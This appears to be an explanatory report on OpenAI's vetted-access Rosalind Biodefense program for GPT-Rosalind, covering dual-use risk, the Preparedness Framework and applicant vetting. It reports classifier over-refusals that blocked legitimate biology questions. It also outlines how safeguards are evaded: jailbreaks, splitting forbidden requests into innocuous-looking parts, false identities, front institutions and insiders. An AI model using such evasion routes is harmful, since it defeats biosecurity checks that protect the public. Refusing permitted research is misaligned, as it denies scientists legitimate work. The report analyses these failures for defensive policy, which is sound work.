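# Vetting and sponsored access in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program

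## What Rosalind Biodefense is and why its model is restricted

Rosalind Biodefense is a program in which OpenAI pays for selected outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its series of AI models for life-sciences research. The developers build tools against biological threats, including natural epidemics and deliberate attacks. OpenAI launched the program on 29 May 2026 and accepts applications from anywhere in the world. It allows only organisations it has reviewed to use GPT-Rosalind, because a model able to help a trained biologist with difficult work could also help someone trying to make a weapon.

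### The announcement of 29 May 2026

OpenAI's post launching the program, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, describes two separate measures. One is sponsorship, in which OpenAI pays for developers' use of GPT-Rosalind and gives them "launch support" while they build tools for tasks such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Universities, non-profits, companies and government-affiliated teams may apply if their project has a clear public benefit.

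The other measure is trusted access for selected US government and allied partners. Trusted access is OpenAI's term for giving a more capable or less restricted model only to users it has reviewed. These partners need an approved mission in public health or biodefence, and can then use GPT-Rosalind for work such as planning outbreak responses or developing vaccines, drugs and diagnostics against biological threats, known as medical countermeasures.

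OpenAI promised to cover costs only for the developers, and did not say in its announcement what government partners pay. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* nevertheless presents governments as the recipients of the giveaway.

OpenAI justifies both measures by what it calls "defensive acceleration," the idea that if AI is speeding up biology for everyone, the people who prevent and respond to outbreaks should get the strongest tools early. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, presents the program as part of a wider effort to detect threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster.

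OpenAI, rather than a government body, set the rules on who may use GPT-Rosalind, and it can change them. OpenAI said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies before the launch, the trade journalist Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. A little over a week before the launch, President Donald Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Buntz observed that, with the order postponed, OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology.

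### What GPT-Rosalind does

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before answering, and it is particularly strong in chemistry, protein engineering and genomics (the study of an organism's whole set of genes). It reads scientific literature, interprets genetic sequences, analyses data and plans experiments. It can also operate specialised software and search scientific databases.

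Suppose a hospital laboratory has sequenced samples from patients with an inherited heart disease and from healthy volunteers, and wants to know which genes behave differently in the two groups. The sequencing machine produces very large files that contain errors. A scientist can give GPT-Rosalind the files and the question. The model plans the analysis, checks the quality of the data, corrects for differences caused by the equipment, and runs the comparison. It can then look up the genes that stand out and suggest an experiment to check the result, which someone still has to carry out. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that OpenAI stresses that the model supports expert judgement and real-world validation and does not replace them.

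OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June 2026, five days after the program's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards, describes the model as GPT-5.5, the company's general-purpose flagship at the time, with further training on life-sciences data. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on the next model in the series, on 30 October.

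Approved users can access the model through ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or an application programming interface (API). With the API, a developer's program sends a request over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The developer can build a product on top of the model without having a copy of it.

OpenAI keeps the model, so it can cut off a customer at any time, which would be impossible if it handed over the model's files. But a developer can build its own product on top of the model, and the people using that product may be people OpenAI has never dealt with. OpenAI then has to rely on the developer to control who uses it.

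### Dual use

Biologists call knowledge or equipment dual-use when it serves beneficial work but could also cause harm. Help with a failed experiment is dual-use. When a vaccine team runs a procedure, gets no result and cannot tell why, it can describe to the model what it did and saw. The model then identifies the step that probably went wrong, which saves the team weeks. The same help would be useful to an attacker whose experiment had failed, because much of the skill of diagnosing laboratory work carries over from one project to another.

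Such help may be worth more to a beginner than facts. Published papers contain many procedures but often leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. In an ordinary laboratory, an experienced colleague supplies it, and a capable model could supply some of it to a person who has no such colleague. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) singled out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as risky in the wrong hands. The company worried both about people with little expertise recreating known threats and about highly skilled people getting help with a weapon.

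It is hard to say how large the danger is. An attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, which OpenAI considers a real but not absolute barrier. The company also acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. It chose to act before the evidence was available because it considered waiting for an attack unacceptable.

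In 2025, OpenAI trained the models it offered to everyone to give only general explanations on dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. An expert could build on these explanations, but they left out the specifics that a novice would need. This makes the models less useful to legitimate scientists, who often want those specifics.

Better sorting of questions solves only part of the problem. SecureBio, an outside group that tests AI models for biological risk, uses a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk requests. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a highly capable model should answer the benign requests and refuse the high-risk ones. The dual-use requests are harder because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might write the same words, so telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and why.

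GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's attempt to use that knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore restricts who can use the model. Yunyun Wang, who leads the company's life-sciences products, told Axios that the limited release was meant to get as much use as possible from the model while reducing the potential for misuse.

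### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI bases these restrictions on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to measure dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

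In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is "counterfactual" to the extent that it goes beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The fear is that familiar kinds of terrorist attacks would become more likely and more frequent.

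A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious agents on the US government's list. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that the spread of the first ability could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the difference between the levels by saying that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

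OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High, but below Critical, in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A High rating therefore does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model.

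Nor does a High rating forbid release. It obliges OpenAI to do two things:

- protect the model with security controls of a set standard, so that outsiders cannot steal it and employees have only the access they need;
- put safeguards in place, before any release outside the company, that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse.

OpenAI says it can meet the second obligation by delaying a release, limiting who can use the model or turning off certain features. It chose to limit who can use GPT-Rosalind.

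OpenAI makes the decision internally. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. For a model rated High, OpenAI also commits to publishing information about the safeguards, though it may summarise or redact that information.

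The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is largely right, because OpenAI says it will choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must meet, but the framework doesn't give those levels. Where OpenAI publishes the steps it took, outsiders can check that it followed its procedure, but they can't tell from the framework alone whether a given safeguard was good enough.

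OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developments in cybersecurity prompted the rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited a breach of another AI firm, Hugging Face, and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in that field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and described Astra as the first model to receive it.

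### Three places where a safeguard can act

OpenAI can try to prevent misuse by controlling who can use the model, limiting what it will answer, and detecting misuse afterwards. The Preparedness Framework names each approach and gives examples of how to implement and test it.

| Where the safeguard acts | OpenAI's name | Examples | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Trust-based access | Identity checks; established customer relationships; tighter limits for some users | Widen access in stages and watch for abuse |
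| What the model will answer | Robustness | Training the model to refuse; removing dangerous knowledge from its training data | Have experts attack the refusals; pay outsiders who find a way round them |
| What OpenAI notices afterwards | Usage monitoring | Automated detection; human investigation; bans | Measure how much misuse the detectors catch and how fast staff respond |

The framework classifies real-time blocking, in which an automated check stops a dangerous answer before the user receives it, as monitoring. But a blocked answer has the same effect on the user as a refusal, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking and monitoring separately. It makes more sense to group blocking with what the model will answer, and to use "monitoring" only for what happens after the user receives an answer.

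Each approach can fail in a different way. Someone with a false identity or a convincing cover story can pass a check on who gets access, and an employee of a genuine laboratory can pass it honestly and misuse the model later. Users can get past refusals with a jailbreak, a request worded to get around the model's training. Monitoring may catch an attacker, but the attacker keeps whatever information they have already read. Monitoring's value therefore depends on how quickly it detects misuse and how much more work the attacker would have to do before the information became dangerous.

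The framework lets OpenAI rely on just one of the three approaches for a given route to harm, if that approach deals with the route sufficiently. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard", and it left out the real-time blocking that it uses on its widely available flagship models. It therefore relies mostly on the approach for which the framework has the weakest test. Experts can try to get past a model's refusals in advance and count how often the refusals fail. For trust-based access, the only assessment that OpenAI suggests is to admit more users gradually and monitor them for abuse. This can reveal a bad admission only after the person has had access to the model, and only if the monitoring works.

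## July 2025 to April 2026: vetted access to biology models before the program

Before OpenAI had a model that it rated High in biology, it was already planning to give some biologists more help than the general public. In June 2025, it wrote that it was working out how to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for work such as developing diagnostics and medical countermeasures. In July, it released a product whose safeguards withheld practical help from these biologists.

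### ChatGPT agent and the answers it withheld

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High capability in biology, a classification for products that could help a novice create a known biological threat.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the rating as a precaution. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they found errors that could set a moderately experienced person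 back by months.

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories and used them to decide what the model could answer. It also announced that it was building a program to give approved customers more detail.

| Category | What it covers | General public | Approved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refusal | Refusal |
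| High-risk dual use | Practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, such as a virus | General explanation only | Detailed help |
| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations | Answer | Answer |

OpenAI acknowledged that the middle row could include work on vaccines and drugs, so a scientist might not get a useful answer even when every safeguard worked as intended.

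The safeguards also made mistakes. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had misclassified. It caught 84% of the content it should have flagged, but about 35% of what it flagged was safe. Everyday questions are probably easier to classify, so the 35% figure doesn't measure how often biologists lost answers in practice. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

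Users' complaints give some idea of the friction, although satisfied users seldom post. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan said OpenAI's system blocked the answer to a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes during a viral infection. The researcher who started the thread had complained about a year earlier that OpenAI was blocking legitimate laboratory protocols, and was now having answers blocked again. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another user, csernab, reported frequent warnings while debugging code and summarising results.

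The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had also given some users dangerous step-by-step guides which, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. If these accounts are right, the models were refusing some legitimate requests while answering some dangerous ones, and making them stricter or more lenient for everyone would have fixed one problem by worsening the other.

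### The Life Science Research Special Access Program

OpenAI responded by making exceptions for certain institutions. On its help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The terms below appeared on that page in early July 2026.

The program was for "select institutions" that already had a service agreement with OpenAI, so a scientist with only a personal subscription could not apply. Institutions had to ask their account representative for an application.

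OpenAI reviewed each institution's biosafety controls, security and intended use of the model. OpenAI published no minimum standard for any of these, so applicants couldn't tell in advance whether they would pass. Scientists at approved institutions could get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, might get practical help with a failing virus culture. OpenAI still blocked help with weaponization and "other acute risks", and continued to monitor for abuse.

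SecureBio researchers later recommended a similar division in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 542 test questions and sorted them by risk. They think models should refuse to answer 249 of them even for verified scientists, answer 149 only for verified scientists, and answer the remaining 144 for anyone. Unlike OpenAI, they would make a small exception for biosecurity specialists who passed further vetting, who could use the most dangerous material to test what a model could still reveal. The exception matters for biodefence because a team improving the screening of DNA orders may need to study how someone would evade it.

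### The launch of GPT-Rosalind in April 2026

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for vetted organisations, having earlier relaxed the limits on its general models. Only "qualified Enterprise customers" in the United States could apply at launch. OpenAI named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, which does biological research, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among its first customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* adds Novo Nordisk, Nvidia, Oracle Health and Life Sciences, the software company Benchling and the pharmacy school of the University of California, San Francisco.

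OpenAI restricted only the model, GPT-Rosalind, and gave everyone a free plugin that connects Codex to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. People without access to GPT-Rosalind could use the plugin with OpenAI's ordinary models.

OpenAI judges applicants on three principles. It summarised them in the April announcement and gives the detailed requirements on its application form, *Request access*. This report uses the version of 27 July 2026, which may differ from the form at launch.

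- Beneficial use: the organisation does legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science, improving public health or strengthening biodefence.
- Strong governance and safety oversight: the organisation has clear processes for reporting misconduct and complying with rules, controls against misuse and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access abuses it), and a named person accountable for safety.
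- Controlled access and security: the organisation admits only individuals with a defined and approved need, gives each of them no more access than their task requires, removes access promptly, and protects its systems against intruders and stolen accounts.

The person who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate and complete. That person must then pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business. A member of OpenAI's team reviews the submission.

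The ID check helps OpenAI catch someone using a false name, and the business information helps it catch a fictitious company. Neither can establish that a real laboratory removes a departing employee's access on time. The published procedure relies on what the applicant tells OpenAI about that. The form mentions no inspection and does not require an ID check for each scientist who will use the model. OpenAI asks so much about internal controls because it leaves the choice of individual users largely to the organisation.

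### Why restrict users instead of answers?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the argument for vetting with the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. A model can check the rest of the conversation for clues about which of them is asking, but the user may have lied. An identity document or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

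Vetting also addresses a weakness in refusals. An attacker can split a forbidden request into a series of questions that each look harmless. This is more worrying because OpenAI concluded, in its analysis of ChatGPT agent, that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Under Wybitul's proposal, the attacker would need a real credential to get answers to the sensitive questions in the series.

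The proposal still involves judging answers. A company would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credential each requires. When the model produced an answer in one of these categories, the system would check whether the user had the required credential. If not, it could refuse and explain how to get verified.

Wybitul argues that if companies require verification only for answers they would otherwise refuse, this can only help legitimate users, who can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. Extending the requirement to answers that are currently available would inconvenience people, but Wybitul estimates that even demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, that is a share of all users' queries, and most people never ask about pathogens. For a virologist, the requirement could affect most queries.

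The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more detailed scheme in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the second level, users would have to show that they belonged to an institution or group with a legitimate interest. At the third level they would also need a reason to use the tool, and at the highest level they would need a specific project that required it.

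These rules apply to downloading a complete model. If the developer keeps the model and offers it through an API, the requirement drops by one level, because the developer can monitor use and users can't remove the safeguards. Someone using a high-risk tool through an API would need a reason but not a documented project. The developer might check the person's government ID or hold a video call, and then look for publications or an employer with a relevant mission.

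The scheme covers specialised tools that predict or design biological material, so it doesn't apply exactly to a language model such as GPT-Rosalind. Carter and Butchello focus on whether each user is a genuine scientist, while OpenAI focuses on whether the organisation can supervise its scientists. OpenAI's approach suits a large company with a security department, but checking individuals would make it easier to admit a good scientist at an institution without one.

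Carter and Butchello based their proposal on six case studies and interviews with 15 other people, not on a trial. The month after publication, NTI said it would next define the risk levels clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

### Exclusion and OpenAI's commercial interest

Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions, especially over newer organisations and those in the Global South. The complaints on OpenAI's forum support this. The virologist in Taiwan could not apply because the university had no institutional account or budget for one. A doctoral student in the United States, who had already given OpenAI an ID, proposed a yearly check of individuals' backgrounds, qualifications and publications.

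OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another route, added since then, that gives vetted organisations fuller use of its ordinary models for biology. But applicants must still act for an organisation, so the student's proposal remains unanswered.

Some users see a commercial motive. One forum poster objected that small laboratories often can't get Enterprise accounts and wrote that "Biology is being monopolized." OpenAI does have something to gain, since in April organisations had to be Enterprise customers to use OpenAI's best biology model. OpenAI also used its announcement to promote help from its Life Sciences team and from consultancies such as McKinsey.

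The closest thing to a reply is Yunyun Wang's explanation to Axios at the launch that OpenAI wanted to maximise use while limiting misuse. OpenAI also didn't count use of GPT-Rosalind against customers' existing credits during the preview. That is weak evidence against a commercial motive, since companies often give away a product before charging for it.

Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate here because they lead to the same arrangement. Carter and Butchello note that companies commonly keep biological models to themselves for commercial reasons and give fuller access to users who meet stricter conditions. A company worried about weapons would do much the same. The Enterprise customer requirement is the hardest to justify on safety grounds alone. It may give OpenAI better administrative controls, but it also excludes competent scientists whose employers aren't Enterprise customers.

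### Restricting data instead

In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposed acting earlier, by restricting some of the data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and the controls each might need.

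| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Accredited identity |
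| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a secure research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave.

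The proposal rests on evidence that training data affects what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a genome model, performed poorly on human viruses after its developers left out the relevant sequences. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

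The last result also shows how someone could undo the protection. Jaspreet Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, pointed out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that if the missing data is still online, other people can use it to retrain the model. The BDL rules would apply only to newly created data, so they could slow the development of new abilities but would leave today's public viral sequences available.

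They would also do little about the danger that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-Rosalind. The upper levels cover measurements of what viruses do, but much of the worry about language models is that they could help people plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. A model can learn to do that from ordinary papers and protocols, which would fall under BDL-0. Restricting who can use the model is a better way to limit this kind of help.

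Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge uncertainty about their assumption that measurements of a virus's behaviour are especially important for creating dangerous abilities. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, and the levels would need revising if that approach keeps improving.

Data controls could also slow legitimate work in an emergency. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak is significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, tests the proposal against the events of early 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using early laboratory data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would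 have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

The BDL proposal is stronger than OpenAI's process on who should decide. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with guaranteed deadlines and a way for scientists to appeal. They think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for pathogen data. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI writes the criteria, judges the applications and sells the product. On the application form, OpenAI mentions no deadline or appeal, and tells unsuccessful applicants only that they may be eligible in future.

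Vetting users and restricting data could work together, as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) argues, but both depend on other developers taking part. The essay also points out that universities reward academics for publishing their models openly, and that few promotion committees would give them as much credit for a restricted release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Another study it cites found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. An attacker turned away by OpenAI could still download an open-source tool, and its developer could not withdraw that copy.

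## May 2026: how developers apply for sponsorship and what OpenAI checks

When GPT-Rosalind launched in April, only Enterprise customers in the United States could apply to use it. Rosalind Biodefense let smaller organisations and those abroad apply for free access through a separate form. OpenAI has to decide whether a project deserves free access and whether it can trust the organisation with the model.

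### Who may apply, and for what work

In the June 2026 version of its application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI welcomed universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams, small and medium-sized companies, and "other qualified research teams". It did not define "qualified" or say how large a medium-sized company could be. In the launch announcement, OpenAI referred instead to "mission-driven companies". Neither description clearly covers a scientist working alone or a large drug company, though a large drug company can apply to use GPT-Rosalind as an ordinary customer.

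Government agencies have their own pathway, but it is unclear which applicants should use it. For example, a public-health laboratory at a state university might count as either a government-affiliated team seeking sponsorship or a government partner seeking trusted access.

OpenAI says qualified applicants anywhere in the world may apply. Kindora's *OpenAI Foundation — AI Resilience (funding pillar)*, an entry in a third-party grant directory, limits this to countries where OpenAI supports its API. The limit is plausible because the sponsorship consists of API use, but OpenAI does not mention it in its announcement or its introduction to the form.

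Eligible work covers most of biodefence. OpenAI lists epidemic modelling, biosurveillance (watching for signs of an outbreak), general preparedness, medical countermeasures, and non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures such as masks and cleaner indoor air that slow a disease without drugs). In December, OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, still advertised the program and named diagnostics and outbreak response among its focus areas. Applicants can propose a new tool or ask for help with one they have already built.

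In its June action plan, OpenAI excludes "dangerous gain-of-function research" from the program, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. Approved users may not use the model to design, plan, troubleshoot or carry out such experiments. OpenAI takes its definition from a US executive order and will follow any American framework that replaces it. An applicant in another country must therefore follow the American definition, even if its own government defines such research differently.

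### Filling in the form

The form asks for the applicant's contact details, followed by five parts with room for 14 written answers of up to 2,500 characters each. Filling every box to the limit would take between 5,000 and 6,000 words.

Lakeside Watch, an invented non-profit in Kenya, illustrates what an application might involve. Its nine employees test sewage from 30 treatment plants for viruses. Infected people shed viral fragments whether or not they see a doctor, so a rise in those fragments can reveal an outbreak early. The answers below are based on the form's headings and criteria OpenAI has published elsewhere, not on the wording of the form's individual questions.

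The first and longest part, Project Information, has six boxes. OpenAI says strong proposals are focused, technically credible and designed for real-world impact. They explain the problem, why AI is useful for it, what the team will build or study, what success would look like, and how the team will work responsibly. Applicants should also say who will do the work, when and where.

Lakeside Watch's staff need four days to interpret a week of samples. Laboratories report results in different formats, and heavy rain dilutes the sewage, so a fall in the readings may have nothing to do with disease. The team wants GPT-Rosalind to put the results into one format, compare them with rainfall and clinic records, and draft a weekly assessment for an epidemiologist to check.

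To show that AI is useful for this, the team needs to compare the new system with its existing statistical method. It could run both on two years of old samples, from a period when it already knows which outbreaks occurred, and count how many outbreaks each method flagged, how early, and with how many false alarms. This would fit the action plan, where OpenAI says it will favour projects that are "bounded enough to evaluate" and whose results experts review and test in the real world.

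OpenAI is also particularly interested in projects that show new ways AI can support life-sciences research, so Lakeside Watch might offer to record where the model misreads its data.

The next part, Requested Support, has three boxes. The budget request is confusing, because OpenAI asks what applicants could accomplish "with different levels of funding" but offers only free use of the API and the launch support it promised, without defining it, in the announcement. Kindora classes the program as in-kind support and warns non-profits that they will receive no money. This fits OpenAI's description of the offer, so "funding" probably means an amount of model use.

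Lakeside Watch could therefore ask for enough use to analyse its old samples, to add weekly reports for ten plants, or to cover all 30 plants. It would have to show that someone else was paying for sampling and salaries. The sponsorship is worth much more to a team that already has a laboratory and staff than to one that has only a good idea.

The Responsible Use & Biosecurity section has two boxes. Lakeside Watch has risks to describe, even though monitoring sewage looks harmless. Results from a small area could stigmatise a school or neighbourhood, so the team would publish figures only for areas with several thousand residents. A false alarm could waste a health department's time during a real emergency elsewhere, so the epidemiologist would approve each warning. The team would also promise not to ask the model how to alter a virus.

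OpenAI could later check a developer's use of the model against that promise. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes comparing users' activity with their declared purpose. A researcher developing an influenza vaccine has an obvious reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes in a cell's energy-producing parts, does not. OpenAI says in its system card that it looks for use "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". Such use is harder to identify when the application is vague, which leaves room for abuse.

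The Security & Access Controls section has a single box. The terms of OpenAI's separate trusted-access program for its ordinary models suggest what might belong there. OpenAI requires organisations in that program to have basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, dividing sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate. They must also name someone to oversee access and respond to insider threats.

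Lakeside Watch could give two analysts separate accounts and remove each analyst's access on the day they left. Dividing duties would be harder because, in a staff of nine, the engineer who manages the accounts is probably also the only person able to read the activity logs, and would be checking their own conduct. The team might ask a partner university to review the logs. Lakeside Watch would also have to keep county officials from querying the model through its website, under the limits on outside use that OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* set out in November.

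The last part, Team & Organizational Readiness, has two boxes. Lakeside Watch would describe its microbiologist, epidemiologist and software engineer. It should also show that a health department has agreed to act on its warnings, because OpenAI says in its action plan that it wants to work with institutions that can test these tools and put them into operation.

### How OpenAI reviews applications

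OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive, with no closing date. It says it will contact applicants who qualify, but doesn't promise to notify the others. It says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on those it doesn't approve. An unsuccessful team can improve its idea and resubmit the full proposal, marked as a revision.

This makes it hard to use the second chance well. If Lakeside Watch heard nothing for two months, it could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected its proposal or had not read it yet. If it learned of a rejection, it would not know whether to design a better test or hire someone to manage security.

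OpenAI says it prefers teams that intend to license or distribute their work for "maximal public benefit and sharing", and it gives priority to applications with a clear plan for doing this.

OpenAI vets the applicant as well as the project. The system card it published on 3 June describes a review for everyone who wants to use GPT-Rosalind-5.5, whether or not they pay. OpenAI considers the applicant's mission, use case, governance and ability to control access, which restate the three principles from April. The system card adds that non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening. OpenAI says these checks help to confirm that applicants are authentic and to keep out those who are fraudulent, hard to trace or otherwise unsuitable. It does not explain why government applicants are exempt, but it may consider a public agency's existence easy enough to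 confirm without a company register.

OpenAI has not said whether it judges the project or the organisation first. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for organisations that fund laboratory research, recommends judging scientific merit first and then assessing the danger of only the shortlisted proposals, which saves effort. OpenAI also has not said whether an excellent project can make up for weak security. It shouldn't, because OpenAI relies on trusted access as its primary safeguard for this model, and a stolen account is just as dangerous when the project is valuable.

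### What the checks can establish

OpenAI's general customer verification rules give some idea of how the business check works, but they cover many products, and OpenAI may not apply every step to sponsored developers. According to *API Organization Verification*, an OpenAI help page from autumn 2026, an organisation should be ready to provide its exact legal name, address, and tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records, examine documents, and ask for proof that the person applying is authorised to do so. An individual who has to prove their identity needs an original, physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation.

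OpenAI lists mismatched information among the common reasons for failure, and small discrepancies can cause problems. For example, if Lakeside Watch had registered under a longer name than the one on its website and entered the short name in the form, its details would not match the official record.

OpenAI does not say what its compliance screening covers. Banks' compliance screening includes checking customers against official sanctions lists. Feldman and colleagues want companies that host biological AI tools to check users against the US government's lists of sanctioned parties, foreign terrorist organisations and businesses subject to export restrictions, and to exclude anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons. OpenAI may do something similar.

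| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | The person applying is who they claim to be | What that person intends, and who else will use the model |
| Business records | The organisation legally exists | Whether it is a front for someone else |
| Compliance screening | The applicant does not appear on the lists consulted | Whether an unlisted applicant is dangerous |
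| Review of mission and use | The project makes sense and suits the organisation | Whether the team will do what it proposes |
| Review of governance and access | The organisation describes suitable rules | Whether staff follow them, now or in a year |

The checks expose false names and invented companies. They also make misuse easier to trace, because OpenAI knows which organisation to ask about a suspicious request. Feldman and colleagues expect this traceability to deter lone attackers, but acknowledge that a determined government could set up a front institution that is properly registered, employs real scientists and isn't on any list.

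Vetting is also weak against an insider with a clean record, who could do legitimate work while slowly gathering knowledge for another purpose. Feldman and colleagues say that such careful misuse would be hard to detect even with long-term monitoring, and that no access control system fully solves the problem.

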